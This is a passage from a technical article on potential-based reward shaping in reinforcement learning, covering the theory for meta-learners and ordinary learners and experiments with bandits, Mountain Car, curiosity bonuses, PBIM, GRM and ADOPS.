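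Applying the proof to this pseudo-reward shows the error. The imagined path has only zero rewards, so φ is 0 everywhere along it. If r′ = 2, then Δ = 2, and the constructed task pays 3 for a and 2 for a′. Under the proof's calculation, the shaped value is 3 + 0 = 3 for a and 2 + 2 = 4 for a′, so shaping appears to reverse the choice. But the agent would observe the reward of 3 and receive another 3 as pseudo-reward, so the correct values are 6 for a and 4 for a′, and a is still the better choice.

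The 1999 theorem avoids this problem because its pseudo-reward is a function of the state, action and next state, fixed before the task rewards are chosen, so it cannot copy them. A pseudo-reward on histories can copy them because the history includes past rewards, so the theorem on histories needs at least an exception for positive rescaling.

Pseudo-rewards can use observed rewards in less trivial ways than copying them. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes (2025) proves that a pseudo-reward can preserve an MDP's optimal policies even though its total depends on the agent's actions. Bahrpeyma explains that the method adjusts each bonus using the learner's estimates of task value, which come from observed rewards. The result concerns MDP policies, not Bayes-optimal algorithms, but it relies on the same kind of dependence on observed rewards.

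If a pseudo-reward does not depend on observed rewards, as with visit counts and most novelty bonuses, the false entry of 0 makes no difference. The proof still covers only a violation on the agent's first move, because the constructed task starts in the state where the violation occurs, with an empty record. A bonus might fit the potential on that move and violate the formula later.

The construction extends to a later violation if its three states have not appeared before and the earlier path never repeats a state. The task can then lead the agent along that path, offering one action at each point, before presenting the choice. If states do repeat, the earlier moves may contradict the transitions that the construction needs. For example, action a may already have led from the same state to somewhere other than s_a. A full proof would have to handle these cases, perhaps by using random transitions.

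The sufficiency result therefore holds for any bounded potential, including one that depends on observed rewards. The converse is narrower. A pseudo-reward that ignores observed rewards and breaks the formula on the first move of the construction will mislead the meta-learner in some task.

### Near-optimal algorithms and limited horizons

In practice, a meta-learner will rarely find an exactly optimal algorithm. But if the potential is bounded, an algorithm within ε of the best in the shaped BAMDP is also within ε of the best in the original. The same holds for policies in an ordinary MDP.

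An algorithm that plans only k steps ahead is different, because the boundary term has not yet vanished at its horizon. Lidayan and colleagues consider an algorithm that maximises its shaped return over k steps, and they bound how much it loses over its whole lifetime compared with the Bayes-optimal algorithm:

Regret ≤ 2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ))

Here φ_max and R_max are the largest absolute values of the potential and the task reward. The first part of the bound comes from the potential left over at the horizon. At worst, this leftover potential adds γᵏφ_max to a bad algorithm's return and subtracts the same amount from a good one's. The second part covers task rewards beyond the horizon. The algorithm ignores these rewards, which would cause losses even without shaping.

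For the caterpillar with its repayable bonus, φ_max is 157.9, R_max is 150 and γ is 0.95. The bound is then

2 × 0.95ᵏ × (157.9 + 2850).

With k = 10 this is about 3,600, which is too large to be useful for a problem whose best expected return is 600. With k = 100 it falls to 35.6, only 1.9 of which comes from the potential, and with k = 200 it is 0.2. Lidayan and colleagues add that once 2γᵏφ_max falls below d, shaping stops affecting an algorithm that cannot distinguish returns less than d apart. For the caterpillar with d = 1, that takes a horizon of 113 steps.

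The leftover potential can also be useful, by standing in for rewards that a short plan does not reach. Eck and colleagues tested this in RockSample, a standard problem where an agent moves around a grid, checks rocks of unknown quality, and earns 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for a bad one and 10 for leaving. With a short horizon, the agent tended to take the certain 10 for leaving and miss the rewards from sampling more rocks. A potential that favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving raised the agent's unshaped reward considerably. A poor potential could also make a short-sighted planner worse, and the bound limits that damage only when the horizon is long.

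### A test with two slot machines

Lidayan and colleagues tested a BAMPF on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. One of the two arms paid 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better arm was chosen at random for each task. The agent had 10 pulls per task. It was a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, so it could learn from payouts during a task without changing its weights. At each step, its inputs were the last arm pulled, the payout and the number of pulls left. The meta-learner, a standard training algorithm called A2C, adjusted the weights across many tasks.

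Regret is the sum, over the 10 pulls, of the difference between 0.9 and the chosen arm's reward probability. Always choosing the better arm gives a regret of 0, and choosing at random gives an average of 4. An agent has to guess at first, so the best achievable average is about 0.62.

Without shaping, the early agents switched between arms too much, and A2C only gradually trained them to switch less. The researchers therefore chose a potential that encourages staying with a successful arm: the number of times the agent has pulled the first arm that paid. They compared three conditions, with 10 training runs each:

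| Pseudo-reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Slowly reached the optimal strategy |
| BAMPF based on the pull count | Reached the optimal strategy faster |
| The pull count itself | Settled on an agent that stayed too long with the first arm that paid |

The pseudo-rewards given to an agent that wins on its first pull and never switches explain the difference. The discount factor was 0.8, and the researchers set the potential to zero after the last pull.

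| Pull | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| BAMPF | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −9 |

The discounted BAMPF pseudo-rewards add up to zero, while the raw pull counts add up to about 17. Even an agent that knew the better arm from the start could expect a discounted task return of only about 4.

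Sometimes the first arm to give a reward is the bad one. If the agent starts with a random arm, this happens on the first pull in 5% of tasks. Later failures should make the agent switch, which would gain 0.8 per pull on average. But with the raw count as a pseudo-reward, each switch gives up 1 immediately and another 1 at every remaining step. Staying with the bad arm therefore earns more shaped reward, however often it fails. An agent that stays for all 10 pulls has a regret of 8.

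Setting the final potential to zero was essential. Otherwise, each pull of the first winning arm would have added 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, to the discounted return. Leaving a certainly bad arm on the last pull gains the same amount, 0.8 × 0.8⁹, so with any doubt about which arm was better, the agent would have done best to stay with the first winner.

The experiment shows that a BAMPF can speed up meta-learning without changing the end result, and that the same measure can do lasting damage when used as a raw bonus. But it is a weak test of exploration. One arm always gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so a reward from one arm is exactly as informative as a failure from the other. The agent therefore learns the same amount from either arm, and the Bayes-optimal strategy is to choose the arm that currently looks better. A problem like the caterpillar's, where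 the agent must give up reward to learn something, would test more directly whether a BAMPF can help a meta-learner discover when exploring is worth the lost reward.

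## Shaping an ordinary learner: potentials that only rise

A meta-learner compares learning algorithms by their return over a whole lifetime, whereas an ordinary learner compares policies by their return over one episode. This makes a BAMPF less safe for the ordinary learner, because the history carries over from one episode to the next. If an episode lasts N steps, a policy's expected shaped return is

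E[G′] = E[G] + γᴺ E[φ(end)] − φ(start).

Here φ(start) and φ(end) are the potentials of the agent's history at the beginning and end of the episode. As with potentials on states, the boundary term can change the ranking of policies, because a policy that finishes with a high potential gets an advantage unrelated to the task.

Suppose the potential is the agent's error in predicting its latest observation, which is 10 in front of a noisy TV and 0 elsewhere. With eight-step episodes and γ = 0.95, ending an episode in front of the TV adds 0.95⁸ × 10 ≈ 6.6 to the return. The policy that maximizes shaped return therefore goes there whenever the detour gives up less than 6.6 in task reward. The next episode subtracts the 10, but it does so for every policy, so the best policy in that episode still ends at the TV. A meta-learner would not be misled, because it also counts the later subtraction.

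Setting the final potential to zero would remove this advantage, but also the agent's rewards for gathering information.

### A bounded potential that never falls

Lidayan and colleagues instead require that the potential never fall during training and that it have an upper limit. One example is the number of different states visited so far. They prove that such a BAMPF eventually preserves approximate optimality, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a training step H after which any policy that maximises shaped return has a task return within ε of the best possible.

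For example, an agent has seen seven of a building's eight rooms, and the potential counts the rooms seen. Route A passes through the eighth room and earns 5, while route B avoids it and earns 5.5. Without discounting, the shaped returns are:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent has seen the eighth room | 5 + 8 − 7 = 6 | 5.5 + 7 − 7 = 5.5 |
| Afterwards | 5 + 8 − 8 = 5 | 5.5 + 8 − 8 = 5.5 |

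The potential makes the worse route look better, but only until the agent has taken it once.

The proof compares the policy πₜ that the algorithm runs at step t with any other policy π. Both start from the same history, so φ(start) cancels, and πₜ has at least as high a shaped return as π exactly when

E[G under πₜ] ≥ E[G under π] − γᴺ (E[φ(end) under πₜ] − E[φ(end) under π]).

A bounded sequence that never falls must converge, so after some step H the potential cannot rise by ε or more. Under πₜ, the final potential is less than φ(start) + ε. Under π, it is at least φ(start), because no behaviour can lower the potential. The difference in brackets is therefore less than ε. Since γᴺ is at most 1, a policy πₜ that is best with shaping has a task return less than ε below the best.

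The potential converges along the run that actually happened, but the inequality uses the expected rise, which is an average over everything that might have happened. The two can differ, because an agent could go many episodes without a rise that had a fair chance of occurring in each. The expected rises still shrink towards zero with probability 1, because their sum over all episodes, averaged over runs, is at most the potential's range.

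### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem is stated for any policy that maximises shaped return, but its proof covers only policies that the algorithm runs, because it assumes the potential has converged along their path. If the agent in the building never enters the eighth room, the potential stays at 7 forever. Route A then still has the highest shaped return, although its unshaped return is half a point lower than route B's.

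The theorem also does not guarantee that the learner will find the best shaped policy. The learner may settle on a poor policy for the usual reasons, such as too little exploration. If its policy's shaped return is within δ of the best possible, the same argument shows that the policy's task return is within δ + ε of the best possible.

Lidayan and colleagues also give no bound on the wait, H, which depends on the run. A count that can rise from 0 to 8 can rise by 1 or more in at most eight episodes, but the last of those rises could come after a million episodes without one. Multiplying the potential by ten keeps the guarantee, but rises in the unscaled potential must then be ten times smaller for the same ε to apply.

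In the ordinary setting the result is also only approximate, although any ε below 0.5 singles out route B. Bahrpeyma therefore puts the theorem for meta-learning in his class G1, for exact preservation of Bayes-optimality, and the theorem for ordinary learners in G3, for formal results that hold eventually and approximately.

The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length. Suppose the potential has settled at 10 and γ is 0.99. Each step then gives a pseudo-reward of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, which the agent can avoid by ending the episode early. The boundary term is 3.7 after 100 steps but only 1.3 after 200, so a policy that stops at 100 gains 2.3 even though the potential no longer changes. When an episode ends early, the correction adds the pseudo-rewards that the remaining steps would have given with the history frozen. This is the same as multiplying the last potential by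 γ once for each missing step, which reduces the 3.7 to 1.3.

### Mountain Car

Lidayan and colleagues first tested a rising potential on a simple task with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. They used the number of different levers tried as the potential for DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. Over 32 runs, the agent tried more levers on average than it did without shaping, and it still learned to pull the right one every time. A bonus for varied recent choices instead made the agent keep switching levers.

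Their larger test used Mountain Car, in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on one slope, but must first climb the opposite slope to build momentum. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The researchers trained the car with PPO, a standard algorithm for neural-network policies, and ran each condition 10 times.

| Pseudo-reward | Result |
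|---|---|
| Distance from the valley's lowest point | Climbed further early in training, then learned to avoid the flag |
| Change in that distance, as a potential on the state | Kept the optimal policy but did not speed up learning |
| Change in the smoothed maximum distance so far, as a potential on the history | Climbed further sooner and learned to reach the flag faster |

The raw distance had a weight of 4, so a step at distance d gave a total reward of 4d − 1. This is positive when d exceeds 0.25, so a car whose average distance is above 0.25 gains by prolonging the episode. A smaller weight might have done no harm, which is why Lidayan and colleagues describe the raw bonus as sensitive to scale.

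As a state potential, distance penalises the car for rolling back down, which it has to do to gain momentum. The researchers suggest this as a possible reason why it did not help. The maximum distance so far does not fall when the car rolls back. It is bounded because the track has a finite width, and it carries over between episodes. The smoothed version is

Mₜ = 0.5 max(Mₜ₋₁, dₜ) + 0.5 Mₜ₋₁.

If the car's distance exceeds M by 0.2, M rises by only 0.1, and each further step at that distance closes half the remaining gap. The car sometimes reaches a new distance by luck before it has learned to do so reliably, so smoothing leaves some reward for later attempts.

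The experiment applied the correction for early endings, but Mountain Car is an easy test of it. Without the correction, a positive potential would have favoured short episodes, and the agent can only shorten a Mountain Car episode by reaching the flag, which is already the goal. A task in which the agent should survive as long as possible would be a harder test.

### Repairing curiosity

Many intrinsic rewards measure only the agent's latest behaviour, so they fall as well as rise. One example is curiosity, a prediction-error bonus that Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017. A neural network reduces each observation to features that let a second network infer the agent's action, which is meant to discard whatever the agent cannot influence. A third network predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the bonus is its squared error.

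A noisy TV still traps an agent that can change the channel, because the agent then influences the screen. Random network distillation avoids this trap when the images repeat, but Lidayan and colleagues point out that it can neglect places where familiar-looking states connect in unfamiliar ways.

Their repair splits curiosity into two potentials:

- **Novel states.** A potential on the state is the error of a fixed model in predicting features of that state. Unfamiliar states have a higher potential, but the agent cannot profit by staying in one.
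- **Novel dynamics.** A potential on the history is the smoothed maximum accuracy, so far, of the learned prediction model on a fixed set of transitions. The agent gains when its experience improves the model. Random images cannot keep improving it, even if the fixed set includes some.

Both rewards would eventually have nothing left to encourage, so the designer can occasionally update the fixed model and replace the set of transitions. The paper's main text requires only that neither changes within an episode, but its appendix adds that each set must stay in place for enough episodes for the accuracy potential to converge. The theorem requires this stricter condition because each new set can make the potential start rising again.

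The researchers tested the repair on a row of eight states, S0 to S7. The agent started at S0, the only reward was at S7, and each episode lasted eight steps. In S1 and S2, a "watch TV" action moved the agent to one of those two states at random. The agent used tabular Q-learning, and its model predicted the next state that had most often followed the same action. The model could predict each ordinary move after one observation of it, but it was wrong about the TV half the time.

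The curiosity bonus was η/2 times the distance between the predicted and actual states. At η = 4, watching TV gave an average bonus of 1 per step, indefinitely. When η was 4 or more, the agent reliably settled on watching TV and earned almost no task reward. With the repaired bonus, the agent found the reward at S7 sooner than it did without any pseudo-reward, and it did not get stuck. Each of the two potentials also helped on its own. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

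The test shows that the repair removes the trap, but it is weaker evidence that the repair guides exploration well. The fixed model's errors were set by hand, at 0 for S0, 1 for S1 to S3, and 3 for S4 to S7, so the state potential pointed towards the reward from the start. In a larger environment, the most novel states could lie away from the reward.

### Repaying the bonus within the episode

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) handles the boundary term differently. Its method, PBIM, gives an intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the whole amount, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.9, bonuses of 1 on the first three steps have a discounted sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The fourth and last step then gives −3.72, which is −2.71 when discounted to the start.

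At any point in the episode, the pseudo-rewards still to come add up to the negative of the bonuses already received. The agent's next action cannot change that sum, so the pseudo-rewards do not affect which action is best. The proof requires that no bonus depend on later actions, which rules out most forms of empowerment. It does not require the bonus to be bounded by a rising potential or to fade during training.

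A large penalty at the end of an episode can make an agent avoid finishing it while still learning. The researchers therefore also tested a centred version, which subtracts the running average of past bonuses from each new one. They then extended PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), which can cancel each bonus sooner, for example after D steps. They proved that GRM can express every potential-based pseudo-reward that meets their condition for preserving optimal policies.

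They tested the methods in DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was inversely proportional to the number of visits to a state in the current episode. These are the results for the setting with the largest discount factor and the larger of two bonus weights:

| Pseudo-reward | Training steps until convergence | Average episode length afterwards |
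|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 635 |
| Raw bonus | 6.07 million | 62 |
| PBIM, centred | 1.26 million | 51 |
| GRM with a delay of 10, centred | 1.19 million | 38 |
| GRM with a delay of 1, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The raw bonus taught the agent to reach the goal, but also gave it an incentive to delay getting there. PBIM without centring never converged in this setting. In a second grid world, where a Q-learning agent needed no bonus to find the goal, random network distillation delayed good performance from about episode 500 to about episode 4,000. GRM with a delay of 1 reached the optimal 13-step path in all 10 runs.

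Lidayan and colleagues object that PBIM should not cancel bonuses that represent information, because observations keep some of their value after the episode ends. Their objection concerns PBIM's guidance, not its safety. Once an agent has learned to expect the cancellation, it gains nothing by using an episode to explore, even if what it finds would help in every later episode. With a rising potential, the agent keeps γᴺ times whatever it has added to the potential. The term that temporarily distorts the policy therefore also rewards exploration. The share the agent keeps shrinks as episodes get longer, from 13% for a full episode of Mountain Car to almost nothing over several thousand steps.

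### Montezuma's Revenge

Cancelling the bonuses becomes a problem in long episodes. Forbes tested PBIM and other methods in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely score any points without an exploration bonus. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the bonuses had a discount factor of 0.99. To cancel an early bonus at the end of such an episode, PBIM has to multiply it by about 10¹⁹. The agent trained with PBIM quickly learned to stand still and never scored.

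The comparison also included policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which reduces the weight of the bonus to zero during training. It can preserve the optimal policy because the agent eventually learns from task rewards alone. In the game, PIES did well at first, but its score dropped as the weight approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. GRM with a delay of 1 scored significantly worse than the raw bonus, which came from random network distillation.

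Forbes's method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would interfere with the task. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy but the bonuses would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this. If the action is at least as good for the task but would look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. The agent never has to repay a bonus. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and an algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action would be clearly better.

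Every version of ADOPS had a higher average score than the raw bonus. The difference was statistically significant only for a version that phased in the corrections during training, once the value estimates had become more reliable (p = 0.038). ADOPS, PIES and the raw bonus had 20 runs each, while GRM had 10 runs per version and PBIM had one per version.

The study did not include a BAMPF, so it does not show whether a rising potential would work in the game. PBIM's failure does not imply that a rising potential would fail, because a rising potential subtracts a fraction 1 − γ of its current value at each step rather than a large amount at the end. The result for GRM is more relevant. With a delay of 1, GRM rewards roughly the change in the bonus from one step to the next, much as the state potential in Mountain Car rewarded the change in distance. Both preserved the optimal policy in theory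 but failed to help the agent learn.

### Neural networks and stored experience

Pseudo-rewards that are equivalent in theory can also affect a neural network differently. Adding a constant to a potential changes every policy's return by the same amount, so in theory it should make no difference, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it improved potential-based shaping in deep reinforcement learning, as Bahrpeyma reports. This may matter for rising potentials, because once one has settled, it gives the same small negative reward at every step, as a constant shift would. The size of that reward depends on how high the potential has risen.

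Bahrpeyma notes that an agent learning from stored transitions can keep the two potentials in each transition consistent by recomputing both with the current potential function. This gives valid potential-based shaping at that moment, but the agent must learn from a series of changing problems, and the proofs do not cover how well it does so.

Recomputing also loses information when the potential is something like the maximum distance so far. Both ends of every stored transition get the current maximum as their potential, so every transition gets the same pseudo-reward and the agent can no longer tell which moves set a new record. Keeping the original pseudo-rewards preserves that information, but the agent then keeps learning from bonuses it can't earn again. PPO avoids this choice because it trains on recent experience, so the Mountain Car results do not show how a rising potential would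 work with a large store of old transitions.
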